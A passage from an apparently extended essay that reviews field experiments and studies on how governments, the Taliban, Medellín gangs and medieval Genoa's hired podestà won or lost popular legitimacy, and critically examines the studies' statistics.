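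In 2007 the National Solidarity Programme had too little money to reach every eligible village at once, which made a randomised trial possible. Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2015) describe the trial in *The National Solidarity Programme*. They and the programme's managers picked 500 villages in ten districts, matched similar ones and drew lots to decide which half would enter the programme that year and which would wait until 2012. Interviewers carried out more than 25,000 household interviews in 2007, 2009 and 2011. The trial excluded southern provinces such as Helmand and Kandahar because they were too violent.

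The benefits were uneven. By 2011, use of protected water sources was 15 per cent higher than in the waiting villages, and use of electricity was 26 per cent higher. More girls went to school, and sick women were more likely to see a medical professional. Irrigation and road projects achieved little, and household incomes didn't rise.

To measure acceptance of the central government, the researchers asked whether it should deal with local crimes, set the school curriculum, issue identity cards and collect income tax. They also asked whether people preferred a centralised state to a weak federation, and whether they thought of themselves first as Afghans or as members of an ethnic group. These questions come closer to measuring legitimacy than those in the early Secure Livelihoods surveys, because most of them concern what a government has the right to do. The researchers also asked how far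 people believed that various officials meant well.

The table shows how far villages in the programme differed from those still waiting, on the researchers' combined scores. The p-values are in brackets.

| | 2009 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of central government | 0.051 (<0.001) | 0.036 (0.080) |
| Opinion of provincial and district government | 0.120 (<0.001) | 0.050 (0.147) |
| Contact between village and government | 0.201 (<0.001) | 0.071 (0.245) |
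| Acceptance of central government's authority | 0.009 (0.454) | 0.028 (0.093) |

In 2009 every village had elected its council and chosen its projects, but 82 per cent of the projects were unfinished. By 2011 nearly all were complete, and nobody had promised the villages a second grant. Villagers thought somewhat better of officials while the aid was still arriving than after the projects were finished. Beath and colleagues conclude that villagers supported the government for as long as they expected it to keep providing for them.

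The fading is less certain than this conclusion implies. The gain in opinion of central government fell only from 0.051 to 0.036, and a drop that small could easily be chance, but the gain for provincial and district government fell by more than half. The figures do show that goodwill didn't grow when the benefits arrived, although the donors' theory predicted it would.

Acceptance of the government's authority hardly changed in either year, and the programme had no detectable effect on answers to any of the questions about the government's powers. This may be because Kabul has seldom been able to govern the countryside, and villages have long relied on headmen, mullahs and councils of elders. A farmer can be delighted with a new pump and still think the elders should deal with a theft. The programme may even have strengthened this view by showing that a village with some money could run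 its own affairs.

The elections had mixed effects. In the 2010 parliamentary elections, reported turnout in programme villages was 4 per cent higher among men and 10 per cent higher among women. The share of men who wanted a secret ballot for village headman rose by 24 per cent. But men also became less satisfied with their own village leaders, and the share who disliked their leaders' recent decisions almost doubled. The new councils existed alongside the customary ones and had no clear purpose once they had spent the grant. Fair elections evidently do little for a council whose powers are unclear. The programme's managers dispute this part of the results.

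Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2025) later reanalysed the trial in *Can Development Programs Counter Insurgencies?*, using declassified American military records. They find that the programme reduced violence and increased support for the government in the interior, but increased violence near the Pakistani border. The gains in the eight interior districts lasted four years, according to the American Economic Association's *Development programs in war zones* (2025). The proposed explanation is that insurgents in the interior were mostly local men who needed their neighbours' food, shelter and information, so they suffered when the neighbours turned against them. Near the border, many were outsiders who could attack a project and retreat into Pakistan.

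This makes the programme look more successful than the earlier averages did, because those averages mixed two kinds of district. But only two of the ten districts were near the border, and the researchers proposed the explanation after seeing the results. An earlier version of the research, *Winning Hearts and Minds through Development Aid* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2011), attributed the difference to how violent a district had been at the start. The researchers have since tested that idea, along with ethnicity and opium growing, and no longer think it explains the difference. Villagers may also side with a government against insurgents without accepting its right to tax them.

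### Training and cash in Kandahar

The second trial took place in and around Kandahar, the southern city where the Taliban had much of their traditional support. Mercy Corps, an American charity, recruited 2,597 young people for a scheme that offered three- or six-month vocational courses in subjects from tailoring to motorcycle repair. Their average age was 20. Most were Pashtun, only 28 per cent had work, and about half had fled fighting. They were assigned by lottery to receive the training, a single $75 payment by mobile phone, both or neither. The payment was about four months' wages for an unskilled man.

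Asking a young man in Kandahar directly whether he supports the Taliban would endanger him and probably wouldn't produce a useful answer, so Lyall and colleagues used two indirect methods. In one, an endorsement experiment, interviewers describe a policy and attribute it at random to the government or to the Taliban. If people like the policy better when it is attributed to the Taliban, the difference measures sympathy for the Taliban without anyone having to express it.

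The other method used a spinner that the interviewer couldn't see. On one spin in six it told the respondent to answer yes, on one in six to answer no, and otherwise to tell the truth. A yes therefore incriminates nobody, but the researchers can still work out the true proportion in a group:

share answering yes = 1/6 + (2/3 × true share)

If 30 per cent answer yes, the true share is (0.30 − 0.167) ÷ 0.667, or 20 per cent. The questions covered actions that involved sacrifice or risk: paying more tax, joining the government's forces, reporting insurgents, giving the Taliban money or hiding their fighters at home. Stated willingness to do these things isn't the same as doing them, but it is closer to loyalty than anything the Secure Livelihoods surveys measured.

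The table gives the results for these actions in percentage points. The first survey took place two weeks after the payment, and the second seven to eight months after.

| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of training | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Effect of cash, all recipients | 9.6 towards the government | no clear effect |
| Effect of cash on people without training | similar | 10.8 towards the Taliban |
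| Effect of cash on people with training | similar | about 6 towards the government |

By the second survey, trainees were 5 percentage points more likely to have earned money in the past month, but they did not view the government more favourably. Cash had no lasting economic effect because people spent it almost immediately, mainly on rent, food and education. It caused a large but brief shift towards the government, initially 12.8 points in the endorsement experiment. By the second survey, people who had received cash without training were more willing to help the Taliban than people who had received nothing, and 15 points more likely to think violence against an unfair state was justified.

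In an article for the politics site Good Authority, Lyall and Rebecca Wolfe of Mercy Corps write that willingness to help the Taliban fell by 16.7 per cent among people who received both cash and training. In the full paper, however, 16.7 points is the difference between the effect of cash on trained people and its effect on untrained people. Most of that gap comes from a backlash among the untrained, who moved 10.8 points towards the Taliban. That leaves a shift of only about 6 points towards the government among the trained.

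The same caution applies to the study's most striking figure, a 38-point difference among men in willingness to join the government's forces. Part of the difference arose because untrained men became less willing to enlist after receiving cash, and the margin of error puts it anywhere from 16 to 60 points.

Lyall and colleagues think aid works as a signal. Kandahar's young people had little contact with their government and little reason to trust it. They could learn almost nothing about it from one payment, but they could take a payment and a course together as a sign that it cared about them and could get money out of foreign donors. Officials encouraged this belief by inspecting the courses, which took place in government buildings, and giving speeches at graduation. This would explain how attitudes could improve when incomes didn't. The backlash may have occurred because the cash raised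 hopes that nothing afterwards fulfilled. Lyall and Wolfe report that people who got only cash were the angriest about being unable to find work.

The signalling theory is plausible, but the trial didn't test it directly, and Lyall and colleagues call it speculative because it wasn't in their original plan. The timing also complicates the theory. *Reducing Youth Support for Violence through Training and Cash Transfers in Afghanistan* (Lyall, Imai and Zhou), a shorter account of the trial, explains that the untrained group began their own courses in May 2016, between the two surveys. If so, many of them had also received both kinds of aid by the second survey, but in the opposite order. Either the order matters a great deal, which the theory doesn't predict, or something else caused the difference.

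Clerical errors also limited the cash lottery to 1,168 participants, and a third of the whole sample missed the second survey. Still, the results for cash alone follow the same pattern as the village trial, with benefits raising goodwill quickly but only temporarily.

### Harm from insiders and outsiders

If people judged each side only by what it did for them or to them, they would also turn against whichever side harmed them. Lyall, Blair and Imai tested this in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (2013) with a survey in 204 villages in five mainly Pashtun provinces. They used endorsement experiments to measure support for the Taliban and for the NATO-led foreign force, and asked people whether either side had harmed them or their families.

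People whom the foreign force had harmed supported it less and the Taliban more, but people whom the Taliban had harmed did not become more supportive of the foreigners. Lyall, Blair and Imai attribute the difference to group membership. People tend to blame circumstances when a member of their own group harms them, and to blame the person's character when an outsider does the same thing.

The experiment randomised the endorsements but not the harm, so people harmed by foreigners may already have differed from the others. The foreigners also differed from these villagers in ethnicity, religion and nationality, so we can't tell which of these mattered. But the results suggest that an outside provider will lose more support for its mistakes than a local one. Aid can improve outsiders' standing, as the village trial found for foreign soldiers and as Pakistan's 2005 earthquake shows more clearly,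 but the foreigners in Afghanistan were also fighting a war.

### How the Taliban courts worked

When the Americans arrived in 2001, Afghanistan had been at war for 23 years. Successive authorities had given contradictory rulings on who owned land, and many families had claims to the same field. The new state courts cleared little of the backlog. They were far from most villages, charged fees and often expected bribes. *Afghans Turn to Taleban Justice* reports a provincial debate in which the deputy head of Nuristan's provincial council complained that the courts there had "never managed to fully resolve any case", and a prosecution lawyer disagreed.

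Adam Baczko, a French political scientist who did long field research on the subject, argues that foreigners made matters worse. In the SSRC's *How the Taliban Justice System Contributed to their Victory in Afghanistan*, he writes that donors drafted laws that contradicted existing ones and that American forces set up their own "traditional" councils. A UN official in the south-eastern province of Paktya counted four kinds of council hearing private disputes. Powerful commanders used the state's courts to make their land seizures look legal.

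The Taliban had run a judiciary in the 1990s. They began to rebuild it in the mid-2000s, and by 2011 it was well organised. They recruited judges from the madrasas (religious schools) of the Deobandis, a conservative Sunni movement with many schools in Pakistan and Afghanistan. The graduates had already spent about ten years studying the same body of Islamic case law, so the Taliban did not have to train them or write a legal code, and two judges in different provinces would probably decide a case in much the same way.

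The judges also had some independence, or at least appeared to. The madrasas were formally separate from the Taliban, so a judge's credentials as a scholar didn't depend on the insurgents who appointed him. Judges usually came from elsewhere and moved on every few months, according to Afghan Eye's *How the Taliban Won?* (2023), a review of Baczko's book. This left them with fewer local relatives and friends to favour. The Taliban also monitored the judges, and a litigant who lost could appeal to a higher court.

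The Taliban had few courtrooms because a building would have attracted an air strike. *Courting Civilians During Conflict* (Grasse, Sexton and Wright, 2024) describes a mobile service in which the Taliban left contact details in villages and a judge came when somebody rang. Judges mostly heard civil cases about land, property and divorce. In Andar, a district of Ghazni province, two families had long disputed whether a land sale in the 1950s included a neighbouring vineyard. A Taliban judge ordered both families to bring their papers and ruled for the seller after two days.

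The speed of Taliban courts mattered because their verdicts were also enforced. In Ghaziabad, a district in the east, two families had taken a dispute over a forest to arbitration, and the loser had ignored the decision without penalty. When Taliban judges settled the same dispute, they threatened arson against whichever family broke the settlement. The judges had no police and relied on Taliban fighters to enforce their rulings. This worked well against ordinary villagers but less well against the more powerful Taliban commanders, who could resist a judge.

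The courts were not impartial towards everyone. Baczko found that they favoured Pashtuns while denying that ethnicity mattered, gave Shia Muslims a lower status, and were especially severe towards women. They left heads of families to punish women at home. By protecting private property, they helped people whom warlords had robbed, but also restored the inequalities of the pre-war countryside. *The Ruling Class*, in Newsweek Pakistan, quotes a government judge from Ghazni who conceded that Taliban trials were quick and perhaps free of corruption, but said they were "usually not fair", because a proper court needs time to examine evidence and witnesses.

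### Users who did not support the Taliban

Many people who used the courts had no wish to live under the Taliban. In 2020 John Sopko, the American official who audited reconstruction spending, told a congressional hearing that three Afghans he worked with had each advised relatives to take a dispute to the Taliban rather than to the government. The three were presumably not Taliban sympathisers, but they wanted a decision and knew the Taliban would give one.

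Grasse and colleagues tried to measure how the courts affected opinion more widely. They used records of which districts had Taliban courts between 2011 and 2013, and quarterly nationwide surveys that NATO commissioned. The Taliban chose where to send judges, so simply comparing districts with and without courts would be misleading. The researchers therefore weighted the districts without courts so that their average followed the same trend as the court districts before the judges arrived. They treated any later divergence as the effect of the courts.

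After a Taliban court arrived, the share of people who said they would take a dispute to a state court fell by 7 percentage points, from a typical level of about 46 per cent. The share who thought a Taliban return to power would be good for the country rose by 5 points, from about 21 per cent. People also rated the government's performance lower. These changes are substantial given that the courts were just a few judges who travelled by motorcycle or sat in borrowed rooms, but most people in these districts still did not want the Taliban back. The question about courts concerned a hypothetical dispute, so the answers don't show how many people actually went to a Taliban judge.

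Grasse and colleagues consider three reasons why courts might win cooperation: legitimacy, fear and what they call vested interest. A person who has won a field in a Taliban court needs the Taliban to stay, because the loser may reopen the case under the government. Neighbours who are tired of the feud have the same interest. In Ghaziabad, even villagers who disliked the Taliban approved of the ruling on the forest.

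Vested interest can look like loyalty. A man who hides a Taliban fighter because a Taliban court awarded him a field is taking the risk to keep the field, and a government that credibly promised to honour the verdict might win him over. Weber would have called this calculation of advantage. It is still a stronger tie than gratitude for a well, because the verdict may not be enforced if the Taliban leave, whereas a well keeps working after its builders have gone.

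The evidence fits all three explanations. Once a court had arrived, a district was 9 percentage points less likely to record a violent dispute between civilians in a given year, while ordinary crime stayed the same, so the courts probably settled quarrels. But the chance of at least one recorded case of insurgents threatening or killing civilians rose by 15 points. Through the courts, the Taliban learned who was helping the government. The courts also made the threat more precise. Civilians had more reason to keep away from the government because anyone accused of informing could hope to clear his name.

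Insurgent attacks rose too. Grasse and colleagues suspect that villagers had stopped passing on information about roadside bombs. Their evidence is that people who preferred state courts were more willing to report a bomb, but this is only a correlation, from surveys that began asking about bombs after the Taliban courts were in place.

Fear may also have affected the survey answers. Grasse and colleagues found that people were no more likely to refuse the sensitive questions after a court arrived. The results were also the same among respondents who reported feeling very comfortable during the interview. These checks help, but a frightened person may well claim to be comfortable. Some people may also have warmed to the Taliban because they expected it to win. The share who thought the government had more influence locally than its opponents fell by 7 percentage points.

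In *Rebel rule of law*, Jackson and Weigand (2020) draw on dozens of interviews with Taliban members and civilians who used the courts, mainly in the west and north-west. They conclude that the courts helped the Taliban consolidate territory and make civilians follow their rules, and that the courts pushed aside both the state and the elders' councils. Jackson had already argued in a 2018 report that the Taliban tended to govern an area before capturing it. On this account, a villager might first deal with a Taliban judge who settled his boundary dispute, and only later with a tax collector. By then he might obey out of respect, self-interest and fear together, and be unable to tell them apart.

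### Fair procedure or shared religion

The Taliban courts attracted people partly through their results. They gave quick, cheap verdicts that people obeyed, a practical benefit much like clean water. Their procedures, which included outside judges, known rules and a right of appeal, also attracted people. Religion supplied the rules and gave the judges their standing.

The best evidence on how these worked comes from people who lost, since they got no benefit from the verdict. Grasse and colleagues quote two. One man said he was not upset with the judges, because they had followed sharia (Islamic law) and "I cannot oppose the Sharia". This is identity legitimacy, or very close to it, because his acceptance rests on a faith he shares with the judge. Another man, who had lost his land because he hadn't put up a proper building on it, said he hadn't understood the rule at first but that it made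 sense once he thought about it. He sounds more like the people in Tyler's Chicago study, who accepted bad outcomes from a process they considered fair, although the rule he came to accept was a religious one. Two men can't establish how losers generally felt, and criticising a Taliban court in public was risky.

The Taliban courts' advantage came from judges with clerical training that villagers recognised, a reputation for refusing bribes, and verdicts that lasted. Shared faith alone can't explain it, because the government in Kabul was an Islamic republic and most of its judges were Muslims too.

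Ethnic identity seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Grasse and colleagues found little systematic difference between Pashtuns and other Afghans in how the courts changed their opinions. Baczko's article *Juger en situation de guerre civile* similarly concludes that the courts helped the Taliban gain support across ethnic and tribal lines. A judge from another province was valuable partly because he belonged to none of the local clans. The Taliban's system depended on his having no stake in the dispute while sharing the disputants' faith.

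Afghanistan has no comparison that would separate the effects of fair procedure and religion, such as secular judges with the same speed, honesty and armed backing as the Taliban's. The closest comparison is Nepal's Maoist rebels, who also ran mobile courts, but without appealing to religion. The rural poor liked these courts because they were less corrupt than the state's. But the Maoists had their own ideology, so their courts don't show what fair procedure could achieve alone. An outsider could copy the Taliban's rotation of judges and appeals process, but not the belief that opposing a ruling means opposing God's law.

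### After the Taliban took power in 2021

When the Taliban captured Kabul in August 2021, their courts became the national courts. The Diplomat's *Providing Rural Justice Aided Taliban's Takeover of Afghanistan* (2024) reports that they still won some praise for working fast and clearing large backlogs, though they gave defendants little due process and imposed harsh punishments. A film-maker who recorded the court in Musa Qala, a town in Helmand, told the Pulitzer Center that he was surprised by how much people trusted the judges. Foreign forces had bombed the area heavily and the Taliban had been strong there for years, so the town is hardly typical.

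Baczko expected the Taliban to find the move from insurgency to government difficult. As insurgents, they could concentrate on the few services they did better than the government and let others take the blame for the economy. Once in power, they had to pay every civil servant, govern cities and cope with drought and international isolation. Their treatment of women was always likely to lose them support among city dwellers, and they have since severely cut back girls' education.

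When the Kabul government fell, the Taliban courts also lost a comparison that had favoured them. Baczko argues that they gained their legitimacy largely by comparison with Kabul's courts, and younger Afghans will remember those courts less and less. Until 2021, a villager who phoned a Taliban judge could have gone to a state court instead, so his choice was evidence of what he thought of each. Now he no longer has that alternative, so heavy use of the Taliban courts may show only that people have disputes to settle.

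## Medellín: a city government competes with gangs for acceptance

In the poorer parts of Medellín, Colombia's second-largest city, someone whose neighbour won't repay a loan can go to a city office or to the local gang. Afghan villagers had a similar choice until 2021. The city has a professional bureaucracy, ample tax revenue and about as many police per head as Los Angeles. Yet almost every low- and middle-income neighbourhood also has a *combo*, a gang of 15 to 40 salaried members that controls a few blocks and makes most of its money selling drugs there. Medellín has about 350 of them.

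### What the gangs supply and what people think of them

*Gang rule* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) describes this system using interviews with 140 members of 79 criminal groups, about half of them in prison, and a 2019 survey of nearly 7,000 residents and businesses. Combos break up fights, deter thieves, collect debts and settle quarrels between neighbours. The combos are always there, whereas most city offices close in the evenings and on Colombia's many public holidays. They can also do things the city can't, such as throwing a violent husband out of the neighbourhood.

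The gangs, known as combos, offer little fair procedure. Some openly side with whoever hires them or has the best connections, and residents have few ways to complain. One community leader said that anyone who gets into a fight must pay the gang a fine of 100,000 to 500,000 pesos, regardless of who started it. Combos have some claim to be insiders, since their leaders usually grew up nearby and residents call the members *muchachos*, or local boys. Nobody has measured how much being seen as local helps them.

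Many combos charge a weekly security fee, which people call a *vacuna* (vaccine). The median payment is about $1 for a household and $2 for a business, or roughly 3 per cent of the business's profits. In the survey, 85 per cent of people said their combo charged such fees, but in those areas only a quarter of businesses and a tenth of residents said they paid one. About half of respondents expected threats or violence if someone refused to pay. Among businesses, 89 per cent disapproved of the fee, but only 27 per cent thought it was too high. By comparison, 54 per cent thought their municipal taxes were too high.

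The survey asked people to rate the state (the police and city government together) and their combo. The table shows average answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | State | Combo |
|---|---|---|
| How often it responds to 17 kinds of crime and dispute | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| How easy it is to contact | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| How fast it is | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| How much people trust it | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| How fair it is | 0.55 | 0.41 |
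| Legitimacy index | 0.58 | 0.43 |

The legitimacy index averages answers to five questions: whether people trust the provider, whether they think it is fair, whether they are satisfied with it, whether they think their neighbours trust it, and whether they think their neighbours are satisfied with it. It mixes procedure (fairness) with performance (satisfaction). Like the early Secure Livelihoods questions, it measures approval more than legitimacy in the strict sense.

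Only 46 per cent of people agreed that their neighbourhood would be better off without the combo. Some of the others were satisfied with its work, but some feared what might replace it. People can tolerate a gang out of that fear without believing in its authority.

### Operación Convivencia

In 2018 the city government and the same researchers began testing whether the city could win people over by being more present in their streets. They were encouraged by an earlier scheme in which seven outreach workers seemed to have improved the city's standing in a poor district called La Loma. For the new programme, Operación Convivencia ("coexistence"), the city picked 80 small neighbourhoods, each with up to ten blocks and 1,000 to 3,000 residents. The researchers matched the neighbourhoods in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to receive the programme from April 2018 to December 2019.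 The other 40 kept their usual services.

Each of the 40 neighbourhoods got a full-time liaison, usually a graduate aged 25 to 35, who was meant to spend three to six days a week there. Liaisons passed on complaints about rubbish or broken playgrounds, trained local leaders to settle disputes and sent people to the city's mediators and family services. A task force of city agencies was supposed to act on the liaisons' requests. Residents could also question officials and police commanders at two meetings a year, and the city held a weekend street festival in each neighbourhood to explain its services. The programme promised residents both better results and a chance to be heard. It did not change policing, because Colombian mayors don't control police staffing.

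Versions of the paper describe the size of the increase differently. The largest figure, 60-fold, counts only street staff. The city normally has one liaison per 540 blocks, and the programme provided one per nine. A smaller figure, tenfold, covers the city's whole presence in a neighbourhood. It began as a guess in *State-building on the Margin* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2022), which introduced it with the word "speculatively". *Civilian Alternatives to Policing* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2022), a revision of that paper, suggested instead that attention from the central agencies had perhaps doubled or tripled. The published version, *State-Building in the City* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2026), gives the figure as "at least a 10-fold increase".

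The city kept no records of what its task force did, so nobody can check either estimate. Each neighbourhood did gain one full-time worker for its 1,000 to 3,000 people, at a total cost of about $27,500. That is still modest, though a big change from the almost nothing it had before.

### No effect on average

The researchers had announced two main outcomes in advance: the state's legitimacy score minus the combo's, and the same difference for their responses to crime and disputes. At the end of the programme, interviewers surveyed about 2,400 people in the 80 neighbourhoods. Neither outcome had improved. Residents had barely noticed the programme, although slightly more of them had seen city staff in their streets.

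The researchers had also said beforehand that they would split the results by how strong the state was at the start. To measure this, they had asked roughly three officials or community leaders in each neighbourhood whether the state or the combo dealt with 14 local matters, from thefts to permission for political rallies. The programme did more good where the state was stronger. The researchers had expected the opposite, because people in neighbourhoods with a weak state had received so little. The table gives the effects, with p-values in brackets, from *Civilian alternatives to policing* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the paper.

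| | All 80 | State began stronger | State began weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing or attending city activities | 0.010 (0.286) | 0.052 (0.013) | −0.038 (0.055) |
| State legitimacy | 0.013 (0.136) | 0.033 (0.026) | −0.010 (0.275) |
| Combo legitimacy | −0.002 (0.455) | −0.015 (0.295) | 0.012 (0.380) |
| State minus combo legitimacy | 0.016 (0.285) | 0.050 (0.099) | −0.021 (0.325) |
| State minus combo response to crime and disputes | −0.025 (0.125) | −0.018 (0.289) | −0.033 (0.138) |

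Reported crime also fell by about 40 per cent where the state began stronger, and residents made 63 fewer emergency calls per neighbourhood over the 20 months, compared with an average of 136 calls in neighbourhoods without the programme. Neither changed much where the state began weaker. Yet residents in the first group did not say that the state dealt with crime and disputes more often. The liaisons or the residents may have stopped quarrels before anyone needed to call the police.

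### How much the split can bear

Blattman and colleagues write that the programme raised state legitimacy by roughly 10 per cent where the state began stronger. They appear to have divided the change in the gap between the state's and the combo's scores (0.050) by the state's average score (0.57). The state's own score rose by 0.033, or about 6 per cent.

The uncertainty may also be larger than the table suggests. The researchers calculated the p-values by simulating the lottery 10,000 times and counting how often chance alone produced so large an effect. They seem to have counted effects in only one direction, because an effect of −0.002 on combo legitimacy has a p-value of 0.455, and counting both directions would give a figure close to 1. Counting both would roughly double the p-values for the two gains, to about 0.05 for state legitimacy and 0.2 for state legitimacy relative to the combo,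 which was the outcome announced in advance. A more conventional method gives 0.036 for the relative gain, but its p-values can be too low when a trial has few neighbourhoods.

The result also depends on choices in the analysis. The first version of the paper adjusted for 41 background variables selected by an algorithm. In the stronger neighbourhoods, it found a gain of 0.082 in relative legitimacy, a clear improvement in the state's response to crime and disputes, and a fall in the combo's legitimacy. Later versions returned to the simpler adjustment in the original plan. The gain in relative legitimacy shrank to 0.050, and the other two effects mostly disappeared.

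Blattman and colleagues had planned to compare four groups rather than two, but that would have left only ten treated neighbourhoods in each. They also tried three other ways of measuring the state's initial strength. The split held up under two of them, but not when they used leaders' reports of how visible police and city staff were on the streets, which is arguably the most direct measure of state presence. The researchers think this measure, built from just two questions, varied too little to be useful.

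The researchers committed to the split beforehand and its result contradicted their prediction, so they are unlikely to have gone looking for that result. The clearest difference is in whether people noticed the programme at all. There is suggestive evidence that the programme raised legitimacy in some places, and weak evidence that it lowered legitimacy in others.

### Broken promises

The liaisons' accounts suggest why the results diverged. They logged about ten big events or meetings a month in both kinds of neighbourhood. But in interviews afterwards, liaisons in places where the state had been weak reported twice as many broken promises by the rest of the city government. One had gathered more than 60 people for a meeting with officials, and no official came. Another said that the city's dispute-resolution officer never visited. Playgrounds stayed broken after residents asked for repairs.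 Some liaisons had explained the official rules of police conduct to residents, who then watched the police ignore them.

As in Burundi and South Sudan, people who expected nothing from the authorities would have had little reason to feel let down. A resident had more reason once a liaison had written down her complaint and invited her to a meeting. Higher expectations may explain why people in the weaker neighbourhoods reported less contact with the city than people who got no programme at all. The result resembles the backlash in Kandahar among people who had received cash and then nothing else. Blattman and colleagues point to police reforms in Liberia that also seem to have raised hopes and then disappointed them.

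The explanation is plausible but unproven. The researchers randomised the programme but not whether the city kept its promises, and the liaisons had an interest in blaming other departments. The neighbourhoods where the city failed to deliver may also have been less organised and able to put pressure on officials, which could have weakened the results even without broken promises. Still, the Medellín results suggest that people's opinion of a state depends partly on what it has led them to expect, so a city may do better not to hold meetings about problems it can't fix.

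### Why more state can mean more gang

The combos hardly reacted to the more active city government, although the researchers had thought it might crowd them out. Two-thirds of liaisons reported no interference, and most of the rest said the gang only watched. Combos worry about the police, who arrest their members and seize their drugs, but they saw the liaisons as harmless.

Combos do not seem to retreat when the police come closer, although the usual theory, that gangs govern where the state is absent, predicts that they would. Several leaders told Blattman and colleagues that they governed mainly to protect their drug sales, rather than to sell protection. A quiet street gives the police less reason to visit, and grateful neighbours don't inform. Some leaders said that residents warned them of raids and hid them at home. That would be loyalty if true, but the claim comes from the gangs.

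The researchers put this into a model in which a gang chooses how much order to provide, given how much the state provides. The gang's response to a small increase in state governance is:

change in gang governance = (λπ − γ) ÷ (2β − δπ)

γ is how easily residents can replace the gang's services with the state's, and π is the profit from drugs and other business that the gang stands to lose. λ is how much more protection an extra unit of gang governance provides when the state is more active. β is how fast the gang's price falls as it supplies more governance, and δ is whether each extra unit protects its business more or less than the last. The denominator is normally positive, so the sign of the numerator determines whether the gang governs more or less. When the state governs more, a gang with no such profits (π = 0) governs less, but a gang for which λπ is larger than γ governs more.

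Whether λ is positive depends on who is stronger. Suppose the share of drug profits a gang keeps equals its share of all governance, and it provides four units to the state's one. It keeps 80 per cent, and a fifth unit would raise that by about 3 percentage points. If the state moves up to two units, the gang's share falls to 67 per cent, but a fifth unit would now add about 5 points, so the gang has more reason to govern. Where the state is already much stronger, more state governance reduces what the gang gains from each extra unit, and the gang stops governing, which may be why combos seldom govern in rich districts.

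### The 1987 borders

To test the idea, the researchers used a 1987 reform in which the city council redrew Medellín's six districts as 16. The police and the city's dispute-resolution offices began to work within the new borders, so some blocks came under a more distant police station than blocks just across the street. This difference mattered more as the state grew. The number of police per 1,000 residents rose from 1.4 in 1983 to 3.6 in 2017, and the city's security budget rose from about $2 per person in 1985 to more than $50.

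Using the 2019 survey, the researchers compared nearby blocks on opposite sides of the new borders. One block in each pair was typically about 400 metres closer to the state. Residents of blocks that much closer reported 24 per cent more governing by the combo (p = 0.03) and 11 per cent more by the state (p = 0.19). The increase in gang governance was concentrated where older data on geography and wealth predicted a profitable drug trade, as the model implies.

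No records show where gangs operated block by block in 1987, so the researchers can't rule out earlier differences across the borders. But the gangs did little governing before the 2000s, and the paired blocks were alike on 15 of 17 other characteristics. Nobody has data on police patrols, which is a bigger gap because the claim that orderly streets keep the police away rests on what gang leaders said.

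The evidence gave less support to the leaders' other claim, that governing wins loyalty. Across Medellín, combos that govern more also have higher legitimacy scores (a correlation of 0.55), which looks like performance legitimacy. In the border comparison, however, people closer to the state got more order from the gang but did not, on average, think better of either the gang or the state. They thought worse of both near drug markets and tended to think better of both elsewhere. Residents dislike having drug corners on their street, and the gang's services may only have softened that resentment.

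Residents therefore got more service from the gang when the state competed with it, but the gang was mainly protecting its drug business. In El Salvador, which has almost no retail drug trade, gangs have extorted money from residents and provided little order in return. Blattman and colleagues warn that if Medellín cut its gangs' drug income, for instance by legalising marijuana or treating addicts, the gangs would have less reason to govern but also less reason to treat residents well.

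## Genoa and Sulawesi: outsiders chosen to rule because they had no local kin

The Taliban moved their judges every few months so that they would have few local friends to favour. Medieval Genoa went further by hiring its chief magistrate from another city, usually for a single year, and forbidding him to socialise with the people he governed. It did this for almost 150 years. On the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, rival villages took their quarrels to foreigners, including officers of the Dutch East India Company, because they trusted their neighbours even less. In both places, having no local relatives helped qualify a person for authority.

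### Clan war in Genoa

Soon after 1096 the residents of Genoa formed a commune, a sworn association under elected consuls. Two clans, the Maneciano and the Carmadino, had the money and fighters the commune needed, and the consuls had no power over either clan. The economic historian Avner Greif analysed what followed in *On the Political Foundations of the Late Medieval Commercial Revolution* (1994) and later in a book chapter, *Building a State*.

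Until 1154 the clans kept the peace because each feared the other. They built fortified enclaves with towers even in peacetime, which suggests they expected an attack. Greif argues that this kind of peace also kept Genoa poor. Each new trading right abroad would have made control of the city more valuable and forced both clans to spend more on defence, so neither was keen to win such rights. Pisa, a smaller city dominated by a single clan, acquired far more of them.

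In 1154 the German emperor Frederick Barbarossa marched into Italy, and the two clans began to cooperate against him. Together they won trading rights around the Mediterranean. Ten years later a civil war in Germany removed the threat, and Genoa was now well worth seizing. The clans fought from 1164 to 1169 and again from 1189 to 1194.

An agent of Emperor Henry VI first proposed the outsider who ended Genoa's fighting. In 1194 Henry demanded Genoese ships for an attack on Sicily. The Carmadinos had walked out of the commune and were threatening to found a rival one. The agent suggested that an imperial *podestà* (the word means "power") govern the city, and the consuls agreed. When this man died on the Sicilian campaign, the Genoese appointed a successor without asking the emperor. Henry threatened to treat them as rebels, but they went on choosing their own podestà.

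### The rules that kept the podestà a stranger

The podestà was military leader, judge and administrator. A council chose him under the supervision of the outgoing podestà, and the city picked the council's members by district so that no clan could control it. The new podestà brought his own judges and soldiers. The commune paid him generously but, according to Greif, only if no clan dominated Genoa when his term ended.

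Most of the other rules kept him from making friends. Neither he nor his relatives to the third degree could socialise with the Genoese, marry in the city, buy property there or do business. Each clan dominated its own part of the city, so he moved his household from quarter to quarter until Genoa built special housing for him. When his term ended, he and his soldiers had to leave and stay away for several years.

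Before leaving, the podestà had to spend 15 days in the city while auditors examined his conduct. If he had broken the rules, he had to pay a fine before he could go. Many Italian cities hired podestàs, so a bad report could also keep him from getting his next post. Genoa had a reputation to protect too. It recruited from only a handful of cities and had the contract read out before the assembly there, so cheating one podestà would have made it hard to find the next.

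Over time the Genoese reduced the podestà's discretion. After 1196 he governed with eight councillors, one from each district, few of whom belonged to the families that had fought the civil wars. The assembly of full citizens had to approve major decisions, and in 1229 the city wrote down its laws.

### Why he did not take sides

A hired peacekeeper strong enough to beat the clans can take the city for himself, but a clan can ignore or bribe a weak one. Greif argues that a weak podestà could still keep the peace if the clans were roughly equal, because his small force would decide which of them won.

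Suppose clan A offers him a bribe to help it destroy clan B. Once B is gone, A no longer needs him, and no court can make it pay. It will give him only enough to stop him from turning on A and fighting for the city himself. So the largest bribe he can believe in is:

bribe = (his chance of beating A × what the city is worth to him) − his cost of fighting

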